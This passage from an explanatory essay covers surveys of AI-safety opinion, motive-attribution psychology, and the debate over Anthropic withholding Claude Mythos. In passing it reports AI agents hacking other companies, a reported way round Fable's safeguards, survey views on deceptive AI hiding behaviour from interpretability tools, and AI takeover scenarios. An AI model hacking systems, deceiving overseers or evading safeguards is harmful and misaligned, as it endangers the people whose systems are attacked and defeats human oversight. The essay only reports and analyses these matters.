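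Signing probably carried little risk at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most signatures, because employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their bosses. Both companies endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing may have felt riskier at Meta, which declined to comment. Thezvi noted that the company formerly called xAI was conspicuously missing from the list.

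The organisers also let people sign anonymously, and 267 of the first 1,134 did. This protected employees who wanted to sign but feared the consequences. It also protected those who didn't want to sign, because a manager who couldn't find someone's name on the list couldn't tell whether that person had refused. At OpenAI in 2023, the 23 people who hadn't signed were few enough to stand out. The 2026 letter put much less pressure on people to sign, so each signature is better evidence of what the signer believed, but the total is a worse guide to the views of the whole workforce.

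By the time Willison wrote about the letter, it had 1,324 signatories, including Sutskever, who now runs his own company.

### Where private answers confirmed the agreement

Surveys avoid some of these problems because respondents can disagree privately. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices that companies developing very capable AI might adopt. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues report in *New Survey* that 51 replied and that average agreement was positive for all 50 practices. Only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Disagreement was highest, at 16.2%, for the idea that companies should not release models much more capable than any existing ones.

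Some of this agreement was real. The researchers kept individual answers confidential, so respondents had little reason to fake them. Ninety-eight percent of respondents thought companies should assess a powerful model's risks before releasing it. Even if all 41 people who didn't reply had disagreed, about 54% of those invited would have agreed. Experts from AI companies were also more favourable on average than those from universities or civil society, although companies would have to bear the cost.

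The researchers chose the 92 for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, however, so the result doesn't extend to AI researchers in general. The field is also small enough for the same people to turn up repeatedly. At least four of the 33 participants who agreed to let GovAI name them (Mary Phuong, Rohin Shah, Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton) also signed *Pacing the Frontier* three years later. Treating the survey and the letter as separate displays of agreement would count those four twice.

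Many of the 50 statements also leave the difficult judgement open. Under these statements, companies should impose "appropriate" restrictions, take "adequate" measures against spies, and pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Most respondents agreed with the last of these in 2023, when the question was largely hypothetical. It became a practical question in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked other companies, and people who care about safety gave different answers. *The Pacing of the Frontier* cites the researcher Geoffrey Irving, who says nobody at a leading company should now be working on making AI more capable. Its author is alarmed by the same events but doesn't think the danger has reached that point yet. Both could accept the 2023 statement, because it doesn't specify how dangerous is "sufficiently dangerous".

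### Dissent that outsiders hadn't heard

A field can also look united because its members discuss their disagreements in conversation but never write them down. This concern prompted *Big Picture AI Safety*, a report from the research group FAR AI based on 17 interviews with safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer found more opposition to standard views than expected, and concluded that the field was more divided on many important questions than outsiders might infer.

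Seven of the 17 accepted some version of the best-known story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control of the world, while two explicitly rejected it. Alex Turner argued that today's language models usually understand what people mean, so the old fear of a machine that takes requests too literally no longer applies. Nora Belrose gave takeover about a 1% chance and worried more about AI locking in extreme inequality. Seven wanted regulation and two were unenthusiastic about it, while three favoured slowing down and one was against. When the interviewer asked about the safety movement's mistakes, some people named its insularity and lack of independent thought.

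These numbers don't add up to 17 because not every topic came up in every interview. They also don't measure how common dissent was, because the interviewer deliberately looked for people with varied opinions. No one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which several interviewees criticised, was available to take part. The dissenters' views had apparently stayed out of sight because nobody had collected them before. Fear doesn't seem to have been the reason, since many of the dissenters let the interviewer print their names.

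A newer survey shows how summarising a group's views can make its members seem more united than their answers show. In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risks, estimated the danger and said where more effort should go. In the survey's clearest agreement, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship.

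One critic objected to presenting such results as agreement among the field's leaders. He said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, told them to read memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The survey's author accepted that the effect was real but thought it smaller than the critic did, because attendees' own votes had decided which memos got the most attention and many people had probably answered before reading them. Another critic said a better test of the guest list was whether it included the sharpest opponents of the consensus.

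The objection is fair for the question about seizing power, where people who had read the same memos might well give the same answer. It matters less for the risk estimates, because there was hardly any consensus to explain. The median estimate for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. The group also disagreed about whether to spend more on the risk of an AI system seizing control by itself, the danger that made many of them famous. People who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, and people who expected it later leaned towards spending less. All these figures exclude anyone who didn't consent to sharing their answers.

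### Researchers who misjudged each other

Only one of these surveys tested directly whether safety researchers know what their colleagues think. The company AE Studio recruited about 125 researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and asked them about each statement twice: whether they agreed with it, and whether they thought the alignment community did. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, describe four questions on which the predictions were clearly off:

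- Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they predicted that the community did.
- They mostly thought that alignment research was compatible with making AI more capable, but they predicted that the community saw the two as being in conflict.
- They overestimated by about two and a half times how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much they valued hard work and getting on with others.
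- More than 55% thought that alignment research should draw on more disciplines, but they expected a lukewarm response from everyone else.

Pluralistic ignorance would produce this pattern. A researcher who thinks all her colleagues expect human-level AI within five years may drop a seven-year project, or keep quiet about her doubts to avoid looking naive. The people with the shortest timelines may have talked the most, which would give everyone else the wrong impression even if nobody lied.

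Sampling could also explain why respondents' own timelines differed from those they predicted for the community. AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and readers chose whether to answer. If people with longer timelines were more likely to respond, their predictions about the rest of the community could have been correct and the sample unrepresentative. Respondents may also have taken "the community" to mean its best-known members. The survey dates from the spring of 2024, so its findings about timelines are out of date.

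The respondents did predict accurately which research directions their colleagues found most promising. Tests of AI systems and attempts to understand their inner workings ranked highest, and more theoretical work ranked lowest. The apparent agreement on research priorities was therefore real. One likely reason is that people can see what their colleagues work on and publish, but have to guess at many of their other opinions.

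### Fourteen private answers

In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all beings that can suffer, privately polled a panel of 14 researchers on controversial statements. It then ran the same polls openly on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they drew over 1,400 votes.

The two groups differed on several questions. In the open poll, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from the tools researchers use to look inside them. The panel was close to evenly divided, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. The panel leaned towards valuing extra work on preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale over extra work on existential risk (+1.2), while the open poll leaned the other way (−1.2).

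The panel consisted of different people from the open poll, so the differences in their answers don't show that privacy brought out dissent. A commenter pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animal welfare or on whether AI systems can suffer, and CaML accepted the point. That alone could explain the second difference. Where the two groups agreed, their agreement is more convincing because they were so different. Both thought research on preventing vast suffering was not on track, and in the open poll only three of 73 voters thought it was.

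## Why do people assume a motive behind a company's decision?

Some critics say companies warn about extinction to avoid regulation. That is a claim about the companies' motives, and it doesn't settle whether the warnings are true. Inferring why a person or company acted, usually from the act itself and who benefits from it, is called *motive attribution*. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly by asking students about other people's behaviour. In some experiments people trust what others say too much, and in others they see more self-interest than there is.

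### Taking words at face value

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, had 51 students at Duke University read a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba. Some students were told that the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others that the instructor had chosen for him. The students then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly anti-Castro) to 70 (strongly pro-Castro). In a second experiment, a new group of students judged the opening speech for a debate.

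| What students read | Rating after a pro-Castro text | Rating after an anti-Castro text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answer, writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam answer, instructor chose the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate speech, speaker chose the side | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Debate speech, team adviser chose the side | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

If someone else picks the side a writer argues, that side is not evidence of what the writer believes, so the gap should disappear. In both experiments it only halved. Psychologists call this *correspondence bias*, the tendency to infer a matching belief or trait from behaviour that the situation already explains.

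Individual ratings varied a lot around the averages. The variance for the assigned pro-Castro exam answer was more than eight times that for the assigned anti-Castro one. Some students apparently ignored the essay because it was assigned, while others took it as the writer's own view.

Jones and Harris considered whether the students had a good reason for their inference. Students who read the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, so they seem not to have thought he could have refused. Jones and Harris thought it more likely that students took a fluent argument as a sign of some sympathy for the cause. They therefore ran a third experiment with taped speeches about racial segregation, in which students heard the experimenter give the speaker a list of ready-made arguments. The direction of the speech still had a large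 effect on the views students attributed to the speaker.

The finding has held up in later testing. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias* reports that Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology studies in many countries, successfully replicated a later essay experiment.

Correspondence bias would make people too ready to believe a company's official explanation. A spokesperson is like the student with the assigned essay, because stating the company's position is part of the job. But many people don't believe what companies say about themselves, so something must be able to prevent the bias.

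### When people can see an ulterior motive

The psychologist Steven Fein found that people are less likely to assume a writer believes what he wrote when they suspect he had another motive for writing it. In experiments he published with James Hilton and Dale Miller in 1990, and extended in 1996, students read an essay by someone who had been free to choose a side but might have wanted to please a person with strong views on the subject. They were much less willing to infer that the essay reflected his beliefs than students who read one by a writer who had been assigned a side.

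This is odd, because an instructor's order explains an essay at least as well as a wish to impress the instructor does. Fein argues that suspicion makes people think harder. Once they notice a possible ulterior motive, they consider several reasons for the behaviour instead of accepting the simplest one.

Fein's suspicious readers became less sure what the writer believed, but they didn't conclude that he was lying. This is reasonable, since a person can agree with his professor and also want to please him. A reader who sees that a company would profit from a safety announcement should likewise trust the announcement less, but the profit doesn't show that the safety concern is fake. Fein's evidence comes from a few laboratory experiments, and large replications are hard to find.

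### How much do people overestimate self-interest?

In 1998, Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner tested whether people overestimate how selfish others are. In one study, they asked students whether they would give blood for nothing or for $15. Without payment, 63% said yes, and with payment, 73% did. But when the students guessed how their peers would answer, they expected 33% to agree without payment and 62% with it. They expected payment to make a difference of 29 percentage points, almost three times the actual difference of 10.

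In *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (2021), Lyu, Ho and colleagues repeated this study with 800 Americans and 799 people in Britain. They published their plans in advance so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants again overestimated the effect of payment, by nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation in both countries.

However, these studies compared guesses with what people said they would do, and people may not like to admit that $15 would sway them. Economists have since tested rewards on real donors. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that advertising a $5 gift card made people who had given blood before 26% more likely to donate, and a $10 card made them 52% more likely. In Miller and Ratner's study, the students' own answers implied a rise of 16% (from 63 to 73), and their guesses about others implied a rise of 88% (from 33 to 62). The results for real donors fall between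 these two figures. The rewards and the people were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the students overestimated others' self-interest by less than the original study implies.

Mario Macis, one of the economists, suggests that the difference arises because real donors don't feel a researcher watching them, so they may worry less about their image. He also notes that the organisers didn't describe the gift cards as payment, so donors may have seen them as tokens of thanks. *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), which used records from nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives, found that much of the increase came from donors who switched from nearby drives that offered no reward. This makes rewards less useful to a blood bank, and it shows that people who were willing to give blood for nothing still went where they would get a reward.

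The evidence is stronger for opinions. Miller and Ratner also asked smokers and non-smokers about policies that restrict smoking, and found that people overestimated how much the two groups disagreed. Lyu and colleagues replicated this too, with an even larger error (0.75 and 0.84 of a standard deviation). People were predicting opinions here, so asking for opinions is a sensible way to check their predictions.

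### "They're only in it for the money"

Heath (1999), in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, studied what people think motivates others at work. He asked 74 business students at the University of Chicago to rank eight reasons for caring about a job. Four were *extrinsic* (from outside the worker), such as pay and job security, and four were *intrinsic*, such as learning new things. The students then predicted how their classmates, managers at Citibank and the bank's customer service staff would rank the same list.

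22% of the students ranked an extrinsic reason first for themselves, but 85% predicted that the service staff would. The students expected both managers and service staff to rank pay first, but both groups ranked it seventh out of eight.

Heath had promised $10 to anyone whose predictions were accurate enough. About half the students expected to win, but only 12% did. If they had assumed that others shared their priorities, 62% would have won. He calls the error the *extrinsic incentives bias*.

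He also describes a survey of 486 people preparing to apply to law school. Of these, 64% said they were drawn to law by intellectual appeal or a long-standing interest, but only 12% thought this was true of their peers, and most thought their peers wanted the money.

This seems to contradict correspondence bias, in which observers pay too little attention to outside pressures. Heath thinks people make both errors because they notice whatever is easiest to see. An observer can't see the peer pressure in a laboratory, but everyone knows that jobs come with salaries. A worker gets used to her salary and notices the interesting problem on her desk, which an outsider can't see. The same reasoning should apply to companies. Outsiders can look up a company's share price, but they usually can't see two of its engineers arguing about whether a product is safe.

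The main weakness is that the answers Heath treated as correct were also self-reports. Service staff may prefer to say they want to do something worthwhile, and those who ranked pay seventh might still leave for a better-paid job. The students in this experiment showed no such bias about their classmates, though Heath reports finding one about fellow students in his next two studies. A direct replication by another team is hard to find.

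Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive Cynicism" in Everyday Theories of Responsibility Assessment*, studied how married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players assign credit and blame. Participants divided up responsibility for good and bad results they had produced together, and guessed how others would divide it. They expected others to take too much credit for successes and too little blame for failures, but others were less self-serving than they expected. Kruger and Gilovich called this tendency to overestimate others' self-interest *naive cynicism*.

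The findings on married couples suggest why people make this mistake. Spouses tended to claim more than their share of both good and bad things, probably because they remember their own actions better than their partner's. Suppose a husband says he does 60% of the cooking and starts 60% of the arguments. His wife may think he is boasting about the cooking, but vanity can't explain why he also takes most of the blame for the arguments.

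### Intentional harm and unintentional help

People also judge intentions differently depending on whether the result is good or bad. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. A vice-president proposes a programme that will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make money, so the company goes ahead and the environment suffers. Knobe told other people the same story, except that the programme helps the environment. The chairman is just as indifferent, and the environment improves.

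Eighty-two percent of people asked whether the company's chairman had intentionally harmed the environment said yes, compared with 23% of those asked whether he had intentionally helped it. Many Labs 2 repeated the experiment with thousands of people and again found a large difference.

Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about why:

- Knobe's explanation is that moral judgement is part of how people ordinarily decide what counts as intentional.
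- Others think people want to blame the chairman and say "intentionally" to justify it.
- A third explanation is about conversation. Saying he *didn't* harm the environment intentionally sounds like an excuse, so people avoid saying it even if they think it is literally true.
- A fourth is that knowingly breaking a norm takes a decision in a way that following one doesn't. Someone who goes ahead despite a good reason to stop has shown how little that reason matters to him.

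The philosopher Edouard Machery suggested a fifth explanation, that people see a downside as intentional whenever someone accepts it in return for a benefit. He tested this with a story that has no moral content, in which a man orders a drink and doesn't care that it now costs a dollar more, or that it comes in a free souvenir cup. Of the people asked, 95% said the man paid the extra dollar intentionally, but only 45% said he got the cup intentionally. Critics reply that paying is how he gets the drink, so, unlike pollution, it isn't a side effect.

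Knobe's respondents may not have made a mistake. They knew from the story that the chairman wanted profit, and disagreed with some philosophers only about a word. But that word can cause confusion in arguments about companies. When a critic says that a company "deliberately" put young people out of work, she may mean that it knew this would happen and went ahead anyway. A reader may think she means that the company wanted it to happen, which can be false even if the company knew it would.

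### Love for us, hate for them

People are especially confident about the motives of opponents. Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges (2014) ran five studies with 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. They asked how much each side in the conflict was motivated by love of its own group and by hatred of the other. People mostly attributed their own side's behaviour to love and the other side's to hate. Israelis who showed this pattern more strongly were also less hopeful about a compromise.

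In the last study, the researchers offered some of the Americans money for judging the other party's motives accurately, and the difference shrank. This suggests that people partly know their first answer is unfair, but the offer could also have hinted that the obvious answer was wrong. There is no independent record of why millions of people support a party, so the studies are better evidence that the two sides disagree than of which side is mistaken.

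*Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) offers a reason why such disagreements last. To check whether we are biased, we look inward, find no sign of it, and conclude that we aren't. We judge other people by how they act and by what we believe about human nature, including that people are often self-interested. So an employee at an AI company can honestly say that she never thought about her shares, and an outsider can reasonably reply that she wouldn't necessarily notice if they had influenced her.

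Nobody seems to have asked people who argue about AI the love-and-hate questions. If the same pattern holds for them, safety researchers would probably say that ethics researchers criticise them out of hostility, while the ethics researchers would say they do it to protect people from harm.

### How customers judge companies' good works

Most research on how people see companies' motives comes from marketing. Pam Scholder Ellen, Deborah Webb and Lois Mohr (2006) found that consumers saw several motives at once when a company supported a good cause. They responded well if they thought the company believed in the cause, and also if they thought it was acting selfishly but in an ordinary way, by trying to win customers. They responded badly if they thought it was exploiting the cause or only giving in to pressure.

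Yeosun Yoon, Zeynep Gürhan-Canli and Norbert Schwarz (2006) found that charity improved a company's image when people thought the motive was sincere, had no effect when they weren't sure, and damaged it when they thought the motive was insincere. People were more suspicious when the cause was closely connected to the company's business, as when a tobacco company gives to cancer research, and when the company spent a lot on advertising its gift.

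This creates a problem for any company whose product is dangerous. The company knows most about the harm it causes itself, so its most useful safety work is also the work people are most likely to distrust. Honesty may help a little, since Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier (2003) found that people were less sceptical when a company admitted that it would benefit too.

People can think worse of someone who does good for a selfish reason than of someone who does no good at all. George Newman and Daylian Cain (2014) described a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to impress her. People thought less of him if she worked at a homeless shelter than if she worked at a coffee shop, although only the shelter helped anyone in need. Newman and Cain think people compare the man at the shelter with a volunteer who has purer motives, but don't make that comparison for the coffee shop.

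These are mostly studies of invented or unfamiliar companies, and they measure what makes people suspicious. They don't show whether the suspicion was right.

### When is suspicion a mistake?

Companies do have financial interests. Their investors expect a return, and AI companies and their backers spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections to influence AI regulation. Someone who starts out suspicious of an AI company therefore has some evidence for that suspicion. People overestimate how much money matters to blood donors, but this doesn't prove that they also overestimate how much it matters to businesses.

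A simple calculation shows how far suspicion can reasonably go. Suppose a company delays a product and says it is unsafe. An observer thinks that 70% of such companies care mainly about profit and 30% mainly about safety. She also thinks that the safety-minded ones would delay 60% of the time, and the profit-minded ones 30% of the time, when a delay happens to suit them. After the delay, the chance that this company is profit-minded is:

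(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.21 / 0.39, or about 54%

The delay should make her less suspicious, but she can still think profit is a more likely motive than safety without being biased. If her confidence that the company was motivated by profit instead rose above 70%, she would be contradicting her own assumptions.

Suppose instead that a delay brings so much good publicity that profit-minded companies would also delay 60% of the time. The delay is then no evidence either way, and she should stay at 70%. So if a company benefits from a good deed, that is a reason to discount the deed. The deed counts against the company only if profit-minded companies would do it more often than safety-minded ones.

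Some people call a company greedy if it releases a dangerous product and accuse it of seeking attention if it holds the product back. Either accusation might be right, but a suspicion that grows whatever the company does can't be disproved, which is also the flaw in some claims that dissent is being suppressed.

To show that people in general are too suspicious of companies, researchers would need a set of company decisions chosen before anyone knew the motives, and better evidence of those motives than the company's own account, such as internal emails later released in court. They could then compare that evidence with people's guesses. If people gave an average 80% chance of a selfish motive across 100 decisions, they were too cynical if the evidence showed that 50 were mainly selfish, and too trusting if it showed 95. A single false accusation wouldn't show that people are too suspicious,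 because even when 80% is the right estimate, the motive will not be selfish in one case out of five.

Jones and Harris came closest to this standard because they chose which side the writer argued, so they knew it wasn't evidence of his beliefs. The other experiments had no record of real motives to check against.

### Whose motive?

"Mainly selfish" may not describe a company's decision, because the people who make it can have different reasons. Suppose nine directors vote on whether to delay a product, and a delay needs five votes. All nine vote for the delay, four because they think the product is dangerous, three because they think the company doesn't have enough computers to run it, and two because they are worried about lawsuits.

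The four who were worried about danger couldn't have passed the delay alone, and the other five would still have passed it if nobody had been worried about danger. The same is true of the other two reasons. A company that writes "we delayed it because it was dangerous" in a press release leaves out more than half of the votes, and so does a critic who says "they delayed it because they ran out of computers".

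It is more useful to ask what the company would have done without one of the reasons. Outsiders can sometimes find evidence in what it did on other occasions, when safety and profit favoured different choices.

### Has anyone tested this on AI companies?

Published experiments on how people infer a company's motives seem to be rare, if they exist at all, when the company is an AI company. Pew's question about whether people trust AI companies to act responsibly comes closest, but someone might distrust a company because she thinks it is greedy or incompetent, so the answers don't show whether people assume a bad motive.

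Researchers could easily test whether people are especially suspicious of AI companies. They could tell participants that a company had held back a new product over safety fears, and randomly vary whether it was an AI company or a drug company and whether the delay would help its sales. If participants judged the AI company more harshly even when the delay cost it money, they would be showing a suspicion specific to AI companies. That wouldn't show that the suspicion was wrong, but it would help explain why people disagreed so quickly about whether Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos out of caution or for publicity. Only evidence about Anthropic itself can show who was right.

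## Was withholding Claude Mythos caution or publicity, and how could outsiders tell?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, its most capable AI model so far, and said it did not plan to sell it to the public. Some observers thought the company was protecting the world from hackers, and others thought it was showing off. The public evidence suggests that the worry about hacking was real. But several business motives also fit the evidence, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have made the same decision without them.

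### What Anthropic did

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted the people who maintain important software to fix its flaws first.

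Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. It hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had safeguards that could block dangerous responses.

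Anthropic said in a longer technical document, its *System Card* (2026), that it had withheld the model largely because of the model's hacking skills. It added in a footnote that its safety policy hadn't required this. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risks the policy covers, such as help with making biological weapons, remained low.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, but with extra safeguards. Separate AI systems check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that the safeguards were now strong enough for a general release.

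Fable was initially on sale for three days. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, reportedly told the US government about a way round the model's safeguards, and the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it. Alberto (2026) recounts in *Kayfable* that Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone on 12 June to comply. The company said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known. It later restored access.

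### What independent testers found

If Mythos had been mediocre at hacking, caution would have been a poor explanation for withholding it. The British government's AI Security Institute tested it and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on public sale.

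The simulation was easier than a real attack. The testers told Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network, which nobody was defending, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

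These results confirm that Mythos was a threat to small, badly defended networks. The institute used simulated networks, so outsiders can't use its results to check Anthropic's count of thousands of flaws in real software.

### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is caution. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi compares the restriction with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, a much weaker model, because nobody knew what people might do with it. He thinks the danger from Mythos was far more specific, because attackers could have found ways into nearly all the software on Earth if Anthropic had sold it to anyone with a credit card.

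Alberto, who writes a newsletter about AI, favours the publicity explanation. He says AI companies always keep their best models to themselves for a while, so Anthropic had no need to make a fuss about this one unless it wanted the US government's attention. Thezvi calls Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that a company initially kept from the public altogether. Both can be right, because companies often test a model privately for months but rarely announce a finished one and then refuse to sell it.

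Any publicity may also have been aimed at investors, since a model too dangerous to sell could make its developer look very valuable. *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, by the business analyst Ben Thompson at Stratechery, quotes a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was considering going public at the time.

A third explanation is that Anthropic didn't have enough computers. Pouladian (2026) argued in *The Compute Confession*, on launch day, that this was the real constraint, and Thompson agrees that it mattered. Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing customers, and any computer running Mythos couldn't run something else. Customers who pay a flat monthly fee would have made the shortage worse. Anthropic intended to remove Fable from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when it had the capacity, which supports this explanation.

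But a shortage of computers explains a high price or a waiting list better than it explains Anthropic's terms. A company whose only problem is that shortage has no reason to care whether a paying customer uses the model for security or for writing tax software. Anthropic did care, which is one of the better pieces of evidence for caution.

As a fourth explanation, Thompson suggests that limited access protects Anthropic's prices. Competitors can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, a technique called *distillation*. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If only about 50 organisations can use a model, it is much harder to copy, and Anthropic can charge more for it.

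Anthropic may have had several of these motives at once. Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* in June that the company sincerely believes its safety reasons, and that they also help its business. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had admitted in February that the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

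A mixture of motives fits the facts best, but it would fit almost any decision that was both safe and profitable, so it helps to imagine the decision without each motive in turn. If Anthropic had had unlimited computers, it would probably still have restricted Mythos, since it limited even its partners to security work. If the model had been harmless but computers were still scarce, Anthropic would more likely have sold it at a high price, as it planned to do with Fable after the two weeks. These are guesses, but they suggest that concern about hacking influenced who got access more than the shortage of computers did.

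### Is talk of danger a sales tactic?

People who suspect publicity often claim more broadly that AI executives warn of disaster because it helps them sell. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, describes the incentives in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. A technology that could destroy the world sounds valuable to investors. Frightening predictions attract free attention, let a company present its own product as the safe one, and may persuade governments to impose rules that burden its competitors. Ng adds that some people start with mild warnings, receive praise for them, and become more alarmist.

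There are several arguments against the claim, and each has a reasonable objection.

| Argument that the warnings are sincere | Objection |
|---|---|
| Researchers were warning about advanced AI before today's leading AI companies existed. | A company can profit from a warning it didn't invent. |
| Meta and several other AI companies don't talk this way, though they also want customers and investors. | A reputation for safety may be worth more when competitors don't have one. |
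| People with nothing to sell give the same warnings, and Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to lose his OpenAI shares to be free to speak. | Their sincerity doesn't show why an executive says the same thing. |
| AI companies spend money on safety research. | Some of that research also makes their products more reliable. |
| Amodei published a very hopeful essay about AI in 2024, while Anthropic was raising money. | One essay is little evidence, and hope appeals to investors too. |

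The arguments are strong enough to reject the idea that companies invented the danger to sell products, but they don't rule out that executives consider sales when deciding when and how strongly to warn.

Warnings can also be bad for business. In June, the US government forced Fable, Anthropic's best product, off the market over the kind of danger the company had spent months describing. Alberto thinks even this helped Anthropic by making it look like an underdog, supporting its story about danger and saving it money on computing. He may be right about some of this, but if releasing Fable and losing it both count as publicity, it is hard to imagine anything Anthropic could have done that wouldn't.

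Ng usually avoids this problem by arguing about policies instead of motives. He says it is hard to guess why a particular person takes a position, but people can discuss whether a law would harm open-source software. He still thinks motives are worth understanding, because this helps him empathise with people and predict what they will do. He encourages people to declare their own motives, and says he strongly favours open source. However, most of his letter is about the motives of people who disagree with him.

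### How much the decision itself shows

Suppose a cautious company would withhold a model like Mythos with probability 0.9, and a publicity-seeking company would do so with probability 0.6, because a model too dangerous to sell makes headlines. A cautious company is then only 1.5 times as likely to withhold the model as a publicity-seeking one. Someone who had thought the two kinds of company equally likely should now give caution a 60% chance. Someone who had given caution a 30% chance should raise it to 39%.

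Even this is too generous to Anthropic, because the company also announced the decision to the world. A cautious company has a reason to do that, since it needs software makers to start fixing their products, but it might prefer to contact them quietly. Suppose it would make a public announcement 70% of the time, while a publicity-seeking company always would:

- Cautious company: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
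- Publicity-seeking company: 0.6 × 1 = 0.60

The ratio falls to 1.05 to 1, which would move someone from 50% to just 51%.

These probabilities are invented, and a real company can be both cautious and keen on publicity. But with any similar numbers, people who disagreed about Anthropic before April should have disagreed almost as much afterwards. To go from 30% to 90% confident that the motive was caution, an observer needs evidence that favours caution by 21 to 1. That would take eight independent decisions, each favouring caution by 1.5 to 1.

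A single decision could also provide it, if a cautious company would make that decision 42% of the time and a publicity-seeking one only 2% of the time. The best evidence is therefore an action that a publicity-seeking company would hardly ever take, even if most cautious companies wouldn't take it either.

### Better evidence

A company's claim to be cautious is more convincing when acting on it costs a lot of money. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of public sales, but outsiders can't tell how much those were worth. If its computers were already busy with other paying customers, it may have lost very little. Fable's safeguards were a clearer sacrifice, because Anthropic knew they would block some harmless requests and annoy customers, though most sessions never triggered them. Dianne Penn, who leads product management at Anthropic, told reporters that the company was being "deliberately more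 conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Outsiders can also look at what a company does when it expects no praise. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company says it first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a check it had never done before. This would be good evidence of caution if someone outside the company could confirm it, though any business has selfish reasons to protect its own computers. Anthropic also admitted finding mistakes late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model. This admission is hard to explain as publicity because it makes the company look careless.

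Anthropic planned to make Fable less effective for anyone using it to develop advanced AI models, without telling them. It described the plan in a technical document and said that it didn't want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards, but the plan would also have held back its competitors. Anthropic later abandoned the secrecy, and Fable now openly passes such requests to Opus 4.8. Thompson takes the original plan as a sign that Anthropic doesn't think anyone else should be building the most advanced models, and a company could hold that view out of fear, greed or both.

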